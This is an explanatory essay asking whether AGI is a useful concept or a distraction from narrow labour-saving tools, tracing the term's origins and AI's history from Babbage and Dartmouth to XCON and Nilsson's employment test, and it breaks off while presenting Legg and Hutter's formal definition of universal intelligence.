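# Is AGI a useful concept, or a distraction from narrow, labour-saving AI tools?

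## What does AGI mean, and what is the case against it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed kind of AI that could do roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Definitions differ on which tasks count and how well the machine must do them. Two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have named AGI as a long-term aim. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived or be close when it released its Astra model in September 2026.

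Some researchers think the concept of AGI does more harm than good. They see AI as a collection of tools that save labour on particular tasks, and say that talk of AGI encourages speculation with little connection to what those tools can do. Their opponents reply that general intelligence was the field's goal from the start, that researchers can define and measure it, and that the most general models are now also the most widely used tools.

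### The basic terms

Engineers build or train narrow AI for one task or a small family of tasks, such as reading mammograms. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can use for many different tasks. The usual example is a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next word. The same model can draft a letter, translate it, and find the mistake in a spreadsheet formula. A general-purpose model need not be AGI, because "general-purpose" describes the range of tasks people can use it for, not how well it does them.

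There is no undisputed example of AGI. A hypothetical one would be a program that could do an accountant's whole job this year and learn a paralegal's the next. Superintelligence would go far beyond people at nearly everything, for example by outdoing the best specialists in every science. Writers often conflate the two. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on a US Marine Corps University site, uses both terms for an intellect that greatly exceeds people in every relevant domain. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence or something about consciousness.

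AI systems can also be divided into tools and agents, according to who decides what to do next. A tool, such as a translation program, does a bounded task when a person asks and leaves the goals and next steps to that person. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. For example, a coding agent told to get a piece of software working decides which files to open, what to change and when to run the tests. Both tools and agents can be narrow or general. A self-driving car is a narrow agent, and a chatbot that answers one question at a time is a general-purpose tool.

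Generality, the range of tasks a system can do, is also separate from how well it does them. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman and narrow, and the first large language models, which were general and barely articulate. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind turned the two dimensions into a grid, the Levels of AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise its upper levels: a "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th, and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is classed as a virtuoso narrow system, while the general models of about 2024 reach only the lowest level, "emerging AGI". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and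 Gabriel object that the grid allows only two values for generality, narrow and general, and they propose five degrees instead.

Distinguishing performance from generality matters because many arguments about AGI confuse the two. A chatbot's foolish mistake is evidence of weak performance, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is narrow. Similarly, a program that beats a world champion may not be able to do anything else.

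### Where the word came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, feared that automated factories would let rival states build weapons so quickly that each would be tempted to strike first. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or copy the brain, as long as they could replace people in work from running a mine to planning a battle. The first known definition of AGI was therefore about labour, which makes it harder to treat AGI and labour-saving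 as unrelated subjects.

Gubrud's use of the term did not spread. Ben Goertzel, who popularised it, came to it separately. According to his *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in about 2002 on approaches to powerful AI with broad, human-level abilities. He knew their working title, "Real AI", would cause trouble, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says he popularised the term in 2007. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

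Goertzel avoided "strong AI", the term that the futurist Ray Kurzweil then favoured, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to the builders of systems like the chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers had also already taken "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel acknowledged that "AGI" was flawed too. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means outside highly abstract mathematics. He still thought some systems could be more general than others, and he gave a formal definition that separates generality from degree of intelligence.

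In those years, a small group on the edge of the field championed AGI. Companies later adopted it as a goal, and in 2018 OpenAI wrote it into its charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the systems must be autonomous, so a tool that waits for instructions would not qualify, however capable. They must also outperform people, where other definitions require only that they match them, and the tasks that count are those people are paid to do.

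Each of these requirements was a choice, and others have chosen differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that DeepMind's grid grades autonomy on a separate axis and does not require it for generality. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) notes the assumption that work without a market price matters less. OpenAI has also varied its own wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or economic value. *Our principles* (2026), by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, keeps AGI in the mission but does not define it, and also refers to superintelligence and "truly general AI". The main interpretation in heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) was that the company now puts less weight on AGI.

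### The argument against the concept

The critics' complaints can go into a single argument with four premises:

1. AI's purpose, and its record of success, lie in tools for specific tasks.
2. AGI has no meaning that anyone could test.
3. Talk of AGI breeds predictions that have come loose from the technology.
4. It takes money and attention from better-defined work.

Therefore researchers and policymakers should drop the concept.

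Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna accept nearly all of this argument. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls AGI a vague term that helps technology executives attract capital and escape accountability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues for the second and fourth premises in a list of six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a normal technology whose effects arrive slowly, as people adopt it, so they doubt that reaching AGI would be a milestone of much practical importance.

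Premise 1 makes two claims, one about what the field was for and one about where it has succeeded. The first can be checked against the field's founding documents, and the second against which systems worked and found users. IBM, which is not one of the critics, supports them on the second claim, saying that machines for chess, diagnosis or forecasting made much greater progress than the search for human-like intelligence did. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further. She writes that programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces are separate systems, each built for its purpose, and that the shared label "AI" creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly.

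Language models are the hard case for her. She puts them on the same list, as machines for producing synthetic text, and she and Hanna describe ChatGPT as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. Agüera y Arcas accepts that description of the training, but he argues that predicting the next word well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that masters this one task can attempt an open-ended set of others. Because the two sides agree on how the models learn, settling the dispute would require evidence of how one model performs on jobs that nobody trained it for, and how it compares there with a tool that engineers built for the job.

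Premise 2 is too strong as it stands. Hanna and Bender describe a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit. They call this a much better-defined metric, and an accountant could apply it. A fairer premise is that the testable definitions pick out different things, and that people who use the word seldom say which they mean. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart suggest why people may never agree on a definition. They argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. People who value different abilities will disagree about what counts as intelligence, and better measurement will not settle it. The relevant evidence is whether independent testers reach the same verdict when given the same definition and system, and whether the people who wrote the definition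 stand by it once a system has met it.

The evidence for premise 3 is a record of dated predictions, scored against what happened. Hanna and Bender cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on ending all disease within five to ten years, and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt on AGI solving climate change. But a handful of bold statements is not enough to establish the premise. The record must also include cautious forecasts and those made by sceptics, since a prediction that machines will never do something can be just as detached from the technology. Premise 3 is also in some tension with premise 2, because if "AGI" meant nothing at all, no forecast of its arrival could be wrong. A critic who wants both premises needs a weaker form of premise 2, in which the term has several meanings and forecasters take advantage of the ambiguity.

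Premise 4 is the hardest to test, because doing so means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the pursuit of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would like to see computing power spread across many research goals, but say the pursuit of AGI now concentrates it in a few large companies. Budgets and hiring records can show where the money went, but not what investors would have funded if nobody had promised them AGI. A full account would also have to credit the pursuit of AGI with any useful narrow applications that came out of the general models.

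Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion goes further than some of the critics do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal, which is a request about priorities. They admit that they cannot rule out a reworked version of the goal that avoids the problems they describe. The second premise is also about a word, while the fourth is about a goal and the first, as Bender argues it, is partly about what the systems can do. A vague word can name a worthwhile goal, and a badly chosen goal can still produce capable systems, so a successful objection to one of these does not count against the others.

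On the other side, Goertzel thinks the term is good enough despite its faults, and that the ambition behind it is right. Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal definition of "universal intelligence" meant to apply to both machines and people. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, claimed in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because language models could already do things no one had directly trained them to do.

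These defenders disagree with one another, which gives premise 2 some support. Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that even Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He values it because it lets him get more done, so he is describing a labour-saving tool.

### Four uses of one concept

Part of the difficulty is that people use "AGI" for at least four purposes, and each makes its own demands on the word.

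One use of the term is to name a research goal, as Altman does when he states OpenAI's mission. A loosely defined goal can still guide work, just as medicine aims at health without an agreed definition of it. But a loose goal may be a poor one without anyone noticing, which is the worry behind premise 4.

Another use of the term is to name a measurable property. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) concedes that the subject has lacked empirical grounding and proposes comparing AI systems against a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities. This requires tasks, a scoring rule and good data on how people perform. Researchers can then judge which of two systems is more general without deciding where AGI begins.

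Forecasters need that line, because a date for AGI means little unless they say what event would prove the forecast right.

A definition of AGI has to meet the highest standard when it is used in a contract or rule, because somebody has to apply it on a particular day, and money or a duty depends on the result. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and start assisting it if the rival comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Applying that clause requires a definition of AGI, a forecast of the rival's chance of success, and someone to judge both.

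The concept could fail in one of these uses and still work in another. The $100 billion test might work well enough as a contract term, but it would be a bad scientific measure, because a company could earn the money from a set of narrow products, and a fully general system that its makers gave away would never pass. A graded scale of generality is helpful to researchers but of little use to a court until someone sets a threshold. Premise 2 is therefore strongest against using the concept in forecasts and contracts, and weakest against using it as a research goal, where the critics have to rely on premise 4.

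## Has AI always been about labour-saving tools?

The first premise in the case against AGI is a historical claim that AI's purpose and successes lie in tools for particular tasks. Checking it requires separating what researchers said they wanted, what funders paid for, and what people used. These could differ even within one laboratory. John McCarthy, the mathematician who named the field, took up AI full time during a summer job at IBM in 1955. According to McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), IBM had no interest in AI but tolerated it, including a colleague's program that learned to play checkers.

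### Dividing the work, then mechanising it

In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli tells the history of AI as the automation of labour. The book rests on what he calls the labour theory of automation, which he traces in *Beyond the schism* to Adam Smith, Charles Babbage and Karl Marx. According to this theory, people first divide a job into simple steps, and the design of a new machine then copies that division. The theory rejects the view that new machines come from science applied from above or from a lone inventor's insight.

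A French project of the 1790s is the standard example. The government wanted new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions to go with the metric system, which split a right angle into 100 degrees instead of 90. Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge, had read Smith's account of a pin factory and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight trained calculators turned the formulas into starting numbers and instructions. Sixty to eighty people did the rest, and most knew only addition and subtraction.

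They needed no more because de Prony used the method of differences. In a table of squares (1, 4, 9, 16), the gaps between entries are 3, 5 and 7, each 2 larger than the last. To extend the table, a worker adds 2 to 7 to get 9, then adds 9 to 16 to get 25, the next square, without multiplying. Logarithms don't follow such a neat pattern, but a formula that does can approximate them closely enough over a short stretch of the table. The trained calculators worked out the starting values for each stretch, and the workers filled in the rest by addition.

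Babbage, an English mathematician, saw that the lowest tier of this workforce was already doing mechanical work. He designed the Difference Engine to do the same additions with columns of toothed wheels. *Ben Tarnoff on AI* quotes Babbage's 1832 claim that the division of labour could be "applied with equal success to mental as to mechanical operations". Babbage also noticed that employers could save on wages by sorting the steps of a job by difficulty, since they wouldn't have to pay a mathematician's rate for addition. The British government spent about £17,000 on the engine, hoping for more accurate tables, but Babbage never finished it.

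In the book's conclusion, Pasquinelli extends this history to neural networks. He discusses psychometrics, the statistical measurement of mental abilities, and the single "general intelligence" factor that the psychologist Charles Spearman derived from test scores. Frank Rosenblatt, who designed an early neural network called the perceptron in the 1950s, borrowed statistical methods that psychologists used on such tests. Pasquinelli concludes that AI came from automating the measurement of work and behaviour, not from a quest to solve the "enigma" of intelligence.

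The thesis is persuasive about how some of the methods arose, but it is weaker evidence of what researchers wanted, because an engineer can borrow a method from factory management or mental testing and use it for a different purpose. Pasquinelli's stated aim, quoted in a review in Monthly Review, is to study AI from outside, as labour automation, rather than through its technical problems. He has since widened his account in *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2026), which treats the labour theory as one of four families, alongside theories that explain automation by social conflict, measurement and economic value.

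Saving mental labour is also too broad a purpose to distinguish AI from other technology. As Grace (2020) points out in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, carving a chocolate rabbit takes knowledge of rabbits and skill with a knife. A rabbit-shaped mould replaces both, but nobody would call the mould artificial intelligence. Grace also gives a good general account of when a narrow tool makes sense. People use flexible intelligence for all sorts of problems because they always have it available, but when one problem keeps coming up, it can be worth getting an inflexible device that happens to suit it.

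Critics of AGI say that AI is for saving labour and that it does so task by task. Pasquinelli's labour reading, even if right, supports only the first claim, and he does not hold the second about recent systems. He writes that a single machine-learning model can imitate a robot arm on an assembly line or a driver at the wheel, translate between languages, and describe pictures. He sees large models trained on a society's texts and images as the closest approach yet to mechanising its collective knowledge.

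### What the founders wanted

Alan Turing's work fits both the labour-saving and the general view of AI. His 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained the digital computer as a machine meant to do whatever a human computer could do, meaning a clerk who follows fixed rules from a book. De Prony's workers did similar work. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing had gone further and said that machines would replace the programmers too, because a machine could take over any of their techniques that became routine.

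In 1950 Turing asked whether machines could think. He found the question too vague to discuss and replaced it with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. The test yields no product to sell, and it can cover almost any subject; in Turing's sample exchange the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. He suggested building a program like a child's mind and educating it, and he hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". That is a general aim, although Turing did not use the term AGI.

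McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) named the field in a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which sought support for ten people to spend two months studying the subject at Dartmouth College. They based the study on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

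The proposal's seven topics include neural networks, the theory of how much calculation a problem needs, and the role of randomness in creativity. None of the seven is an industry, a customer or a job. One topic begins "If a machine can do a job", but its point is that a computer can be programmed to imitate any other machine.

McCarthy chose the name with some care. He and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had just edited a collection of papers modestly titled *Automata Studies*, and he found many of the submissions pedestrian. For the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from a book about the AI industry, concedes that companies use the term to sell ordinary software. The founders hoped to build machines that could think as people do, and the term still describes that goal accurately.

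The funder was less committed. According to *Dartmouth workshop*, a short history of the event, Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation was unsure whether money would be available for so visionary a project. McCarthy remembered asking the foundation for $15,000 and getting $7,500. Most people came for short periods and carried on with their own approaches. McCarthy recalled no real joint work and only a few scientific results from the meeting, one of which fed into his programming language Lisp. So the best-known statement of AI's general aim received a small grant, and the workshop it proposed produced nothing that anyone could use at the time.

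### A general program and its limits

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth with the Logic Theorist, a working program they had written with Cliff Shaw. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. To prove a statement B, the program worked backwards, looking for a known result of the form "if A then B" and then trying to prove A. Trying every possible chain of steps would have taken far too long, so the programmers gave it heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which steps to try. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia*.

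The Logic Theorist could only do logic. In 1957 its makers began the General Problem Solver (GPS), which separated the method of solving a problem from the facts about any particular problem. Its main method, means-ends analysis, was to compare the current situation with the goal, choose the most important difference, and look for an action that reduces it. If something blocks the action, removing the obstacle becomes a problem of its own.

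A two-disc version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates the method. A small disc lies on top of a large one on peg A, peg B is empty, and the goal is to move both discs to peg C. A player may move only one disc at a time, from the top of a peg, and may never put the large disc on the small one.

1. The program compares the starting position with the goal. Both discs are on the wrong peg, and it treats the position of the large disc as the more important difference.
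2. It looks up an action that would remove this difference, which is to move the large disc from A to C.
3. The rules forbid the move, because the small disc is on top. The program therefore sets up a subgoal, to get the small disc off A without putting it on C.
4. It moves the small disc to B, which meets the subgoal.
5. It returns to the original action and moves the large disc to C.
6. One difference is left, since the small disc is on B. The program moves it to C, and the puzzle is solved.

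The same program could work on algebra or logic instead of discs if given a different list of objects, actions and differences. George Ernst and Newell later tested how general the program was in *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969). They got it to handle eleven kinds of problem, including symbolic integration, breaking a sentence into its grammatical parts, and a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs.

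All of these were small problems, and a person had to prepare each one. In the disc puzzle, someone had to decide what counted as a difference, say which actions reduced which differences, and rank the large disc above the small one. Much of the intelligence went into those choices. With a messy problem, such as how to run a warehouse, describing it that clearly is often the hard part.

The method also had trouble with problems that require moving away from the goal before reaching it. In one well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The solution requires two people to return together at one point, which increases the difference between the current position and the goal. A program that always favours reducing that difference will tend to avoid this move. On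 larger problems, the number of possible sequences grew too fast for the heuristics to control.

Newell and Simon wanted a theory of human thinking, so they compared GPS's steps with what students said as they solved logic problems aloud. They did not build the program to save labour, and it did not save any. Much of the work took place at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force. GPS failed as a universal problem solver, but others could use its method, means-ends analysis, in systems with more knowledge of their subject. Later researchers used it in programs that planned the actions of robots.

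### Machines that help people think

Some computer scientists wanted machines that would help people think, rather than machines that would think for themselves or take over a job. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working time, and reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating, and plotting graphs. He once spent hours putting data into a comparable form, then saw the answer in seconds.

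Licklider proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work in between. This would save labour, but the point was to let people think through problems that would otherwise take too long. He conceded that machines might one day do most of the thinking by themselves, and he thought the years before then could be the most creative in human history.

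Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the same ambition into a research programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He wanted to make people such as diplomats, lawyers, scientists and designers better at understanding and solving complicated problems. He imagined an architect changing the shape of a building on a screen and immediately seeing how the change affected the rest of the plan. Engelbart thought that people and their tools, language, methods and training should be improved together as one system, so building a better machine was only part of the work.

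In 1968 Engelbart's group demonstrated a mouse, linked documents and shared editing on a screen. Hundreds of millions of people later used descendants of all three. Augmentation, the use of machines to raise what a person can do, is therefore at least as much a part of the history of computing as the goals of either side in the AGI dispute. It partly supports the critics of AGI, because the person keeps control of the goals. But it doesn't support the idea that useful tools have to be narrow. A screen editor does one kind of task, but lawyers and chemists can both use it, and Engelbart meant his system to help with any problem a user brought to it.

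The same office often funded these different aims. In 1962 Licklider took charge of computing research at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. He and his successors funded Engelbart's laboratory, McCarthy's and Minsky's work on AI, and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. An ARPA grant is therefore poor evidence that the US government had chosen one of these aims over the others.

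### Lighthill's three categories

Britain had less money to spread around. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1972) was the result of two months' reading and conversation. He divided the field into three categories according to what the work was ultimately for:

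- **Advanced automation (A)** aimed to replace people with machines for specific purposes, such as reading printed characters, translating text or assembling products.
- **Building robots (B)** was the bridge category. A robot, in his sense, imitated some human abilities without doing useful work, and the category included programs that stacked imaginary blocks or played chess.
- **Study of the central nervous system (C)** used computer models to test theories in psychology and neurobiology.

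Lighthill thought automation had a clear purpose and a mixed record. He wrote that money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted, and he called machine translation the most notorious disappointment. Conventional engineering had often done better. An automatic landing system for aircraft, built with classical control methods, outperformed human pilots and satisfied a regulator that demanded a failure rate below one in ten million. He did praise DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer data. It succeeded because its makers had built a great deal of detailed chemistry into it.

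Lighthill was also fairly favourable to the study of the nervous system. Computer models had helped psychologists to see which theories could not be made to work, and the best modellers were often experimenters who knew the data well. He judged the bridge category most harshly. He found the results encouraging for programs with plenty of human knowledge about a specialised problem, but "wholly discouraging" for general-purpose programs, which seemed "as remote as ever". He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a program has more facts to combine.

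He expected the field to split, with automation moving closer to engineering and the brain models closer to biology. The British government later used his survey as the basis for ending its support for AI research at most universities.

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy's main complaint was that the three categories left out AI itself. He argued that the field's main business was to study the structure of information and of problem solving, whether or not anyone had a use for the results and whether or not brains worked the same way. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. If so, researchers can study looking ahead in its own right, and they need not justify a program that does it as a product or as psychology.

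He also disputed the comparison with automatic landing, which had radio signals to follow and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip would need AI, because the machine would have to find the strip by sight and avoid cows and potholes. The example shows that a more general system becomes worth having when people can't control the conditions well enough for a specialised one.

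Lighthill and McCarthy disagreed most about knowledge. Lighthill saw the need to supply a program with human expertise as a setback for the idea of machine intelligence. McCarthy replied that how to represent such knowledge in a computer was one of the field's central problems, and that most researchers wanted to make progress on it before expecting machines to acquire knowledge for themselves. On this view, a program supplied with knowledge of chemistry was a step towards a general system.

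McCarthy himself complained about AI papers that announced a computer had done something new without explaining how. He also harshly criticised schemes that were supposed to fit any problem once someone supplied the relevant knowledge. His examples included GPS and, with a "perhaps", the "production" approach then in use at Carnegie-Mellon University, which builds programs out of if-then rules. Inventors of such schemes had made mistaken public predictions based on them. He thought one of these formalisms would most likely prove adequate eventually, but asked their inventors to be more guarded in the meantime.

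McCarthy's reply is a good answer to the charge that AI had no purpose of its own. It is a weaker answer to Lighthill's assessment of the results, because McCarthy agreed that AI had been only moderately successful and that nobody yet had a fully general way to represent knowledge.

### XCON and the cost of narrow knowledge

Within a decade, the rule-based approach that McCarthy had doubted produced one of the best-known commercial successes in AI. Customers of Digital Equipment Corporation ordered VAX computers by choosing from hundreds of components, so almost every order was different. Many orders lacked something essential or included parts that didn't work together. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes this step as a bottleneck that Digital had tried many times to automate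 with ordinary software.

John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon offered to try an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. He called it R1, and Digital called it XCON. McDermott gives one of its rules in English in *The Formative Years*. Roughly, if the program is placing modules in a cabinet, has chosen a certain kind of terminal connector that has no panel space yet, and has found a slot of the right type with enough room, it should check the panel space next. At each step the program compared its rules with the current state of the order and applied one that fitted. A typical order took about a thousand steps.

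This worked because the task was structured so that, with enough knowledge at each step, the program could place the parts without ever having to undo an earlier choice. It therefore needed very little of the searching that had made GPS fail on large problems, but somebody had to supply the knowledge.

McDermott's first version had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. He then showed its output to Digital's specialists, asked them what was wrong, and wrote new rules from their answers. Within five months the program had about 750 rules. Handling special cases had required twice as much knowledge as the basic job. McDermott thought there was no quicker way to get this knowledge, because the specialists could say what was missing only when they saw the program make a mistake.

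In late 1979 six experts checked the program's work on fifty recent orders. They found twelve mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of them involved finer details than the human editors usually handled. Digital began using the program in its plants in January 1980. The technical editor for that line of computers became the program's supervisor and checked its diagrams before they went to the technicians.

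Ordinary use was harder than the test. Between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. About a fifth of the reports came from misunderstandings by the person who filed them, and the rest came in roughly equal numbers from wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules and mistakes in the order as entered. McDermott had also intended the program to add missing parts to incomplete orders, and it did. But the plant preferred to build what the customer had ordered while someone rang to ask about the rest, so he and his colleagues had to change the program.

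Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and that it saved Digital an estimated $25 million a year. Those savings did not necessarily all come from reduced labour. Fewer faulty shipments and faster assembly would also bring in money, so we can't work out from the figure how many editors the program replaced.

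Some of the work moved to other people. Digital planned a group of twelve to support XCON in its first year: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain the rules, and three to help other departments use it. The programmers needed about three months to learn its language. Polit, who worked at Digital, wrote that maintenance is probably the largest part of an expert system's cost, and that a system nobody updates soon becomes obsolete.

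The maintenance burden grew with the product range. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that the program had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or some sixty a week. They said the program performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Digital was rewriting it in a new language to make maintenance easier.

XCON is strong evidence for the claim that AI succeeded through specialised tools. It did one job, and it must have saved more than its first version cost, since that version took less than a year of one person's work. It also fits Grace's account of when an inflexible device is worth paying for, because Digital received tens of thousands of orders. But Digital's catalogue kept changing and the program could not learn, so people had to update its rules for every change.

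Digital's configuration program grew partly out of research on general methods. It was written in a general-purpose programming language that Carnegie-Mellon had developed with funding from the Pentagon's research agency. Digital paid to develop the program only after McDermott had built a prototype to persuade a doubtful manager.

### Why some researchers returned to the general goal

Expert systems drew heavy investment in the 1980s, and the disappointment that followed made researchers wary of large claims. Goertzel told Musser that during the slump of the 1990s, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". He and others thought the field had become too modest.

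Some established researchers agreed, including Nils Nilsson of Stanford, who had helped to build Shakey, an early mobile robot that planned its own actions. In his 1995 essay *Eye on the Prize*, he wrote that AI had begun with the goal of general problem solving and had then shifted to programs with expertise in a single area. He wanted the field to return to general competence, and he expected general programs to use specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

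Ten years later, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nilsson suggested replacing Turing's imitation game with an employment test. To pass it completely, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably.

This test links labour and generality, which the case against AGI treats as separate. Nilsson accepted that human-level AI would mean automating most paid work, but he argued against doing this with a separate system for every occupation. He wanted systems that started with a broad set of basic abilities and could learn a job, partly by being taught, as a new employee does. XCON shows why this is attractive, since a program that could read the new catalogue would not need a team to rewrite its rules.

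A large enough collection of narrow programs could pass the test, so as a measure of general intelligence it needs a second condition about how the systems came to do the jobs. It also leaves out unpaid work, and its score depends on how finely one divides the labour market into jobs. But it measures the range of work that machines could do, which is closer to what most people want to know about AI than whether a program can pass for a person in conversation.

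Obsolete's book makes a similar proposal for the present day. It replaces "AGI", which the author thinks distracts people with questions about thinking like a human, with the "Obsoleting Machine", which would do any job from end to end. The author shares the critics' dislike of the word but believes that companies are serious about the general goal, and that this goal is to automate labour.

The AGI community, meanwhile, worked on designs for whole minds. Goertzel and his colleagues held a workshop near Washington in 2006, and the University of Memphis hosted the first full AGI conference in 2008. The participants disagreed about nearly every technical question. Some wanted to combine memory, perception and planning in one architecture, while others looked for a mathematical theory of an ideal learner. They all believed that improving many specialised programs would not by itself produce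 general intelligence, but at the time they had little evidence that their own approach would.

### Aims, money and use

The claim that AI has always been about labour-saving tools leaves out what the field's founders wanted. Even Lighthill, who thought the general-purpose program hopeless, called it "the coveted long-term goal of AI activity". Turing and the Dartmouth group had stated that goal in print long before any company could use it to raise money. It was never the only aim. Newell and Simon wanted to explain human thought, Engelbart wanted to improve it, and many engineers just wanted a machine that could read handwriting.

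The record of funding is mixed, and it changed with politics as much as with results. ARPA gave its favoured laboratories considerable freedom in the 1960s. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required defence research to relate directly to a military function, and the agency began to ask for more specific results. Lighthill noted that, at about the same time, the Japanese government was starting a large programme to automate factory assembly. The Pentagon later became more ambitious again. From 2003 it funded CALO, a project to build an office assistant that could reason, learn from its user and cope with surprises. The project's best-known product was Siri, a voice assistant with far fewer abilities.

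The critics have a stronger case about how AI was used. Until the end of the twentieth century, nearly all the AI programs that did paid work were specialised, and those meant to be the most general mostly stayed in laboratories. But researchers pursuing something general also produced useful tools that nobody had asked for. McCarthy admitted that AI's practical contributions by 1973 were mostly peripheral to its central ideas, citing Lisp and time-sharing. Both were general-purpose tools for people who used computers, and neither was intelligent. Lighthill, too, counted programming languages among the field's most valuable by-products.

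This pattern of use no longer holds. ChatGPT, which answers questions on almost any subject, had 100 million monthly users within two months of its release in 2022, according to Obsolete. Critics can therefore no longer point to a history in which only narrow systems found users, though popularity doesn't prove that a general model does any particular job better than a specialised tool would. The narrow systems of the 1980s also had an advantage that has since weakened. Nobody then knew how to build a program that could learn a wide range of tasks, so paying people to write the rules by hand was often the only way to get a useful result.

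## Can AGI be defined well enough to say whether it exists?

Researchers have proposed definitions of AGI ranging from a mathematical formula to a battery of psychological tests, and several of them yield a number. These definitions challenge the second premise in the case against AGI, which is that the term has no testable meaning. Whether the number can show that AGI exists depends on what it measures and how high it has to be.

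### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter gave the most abstract definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps the money. The best guess is always one head if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

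Their formula scores an agent by adding up how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

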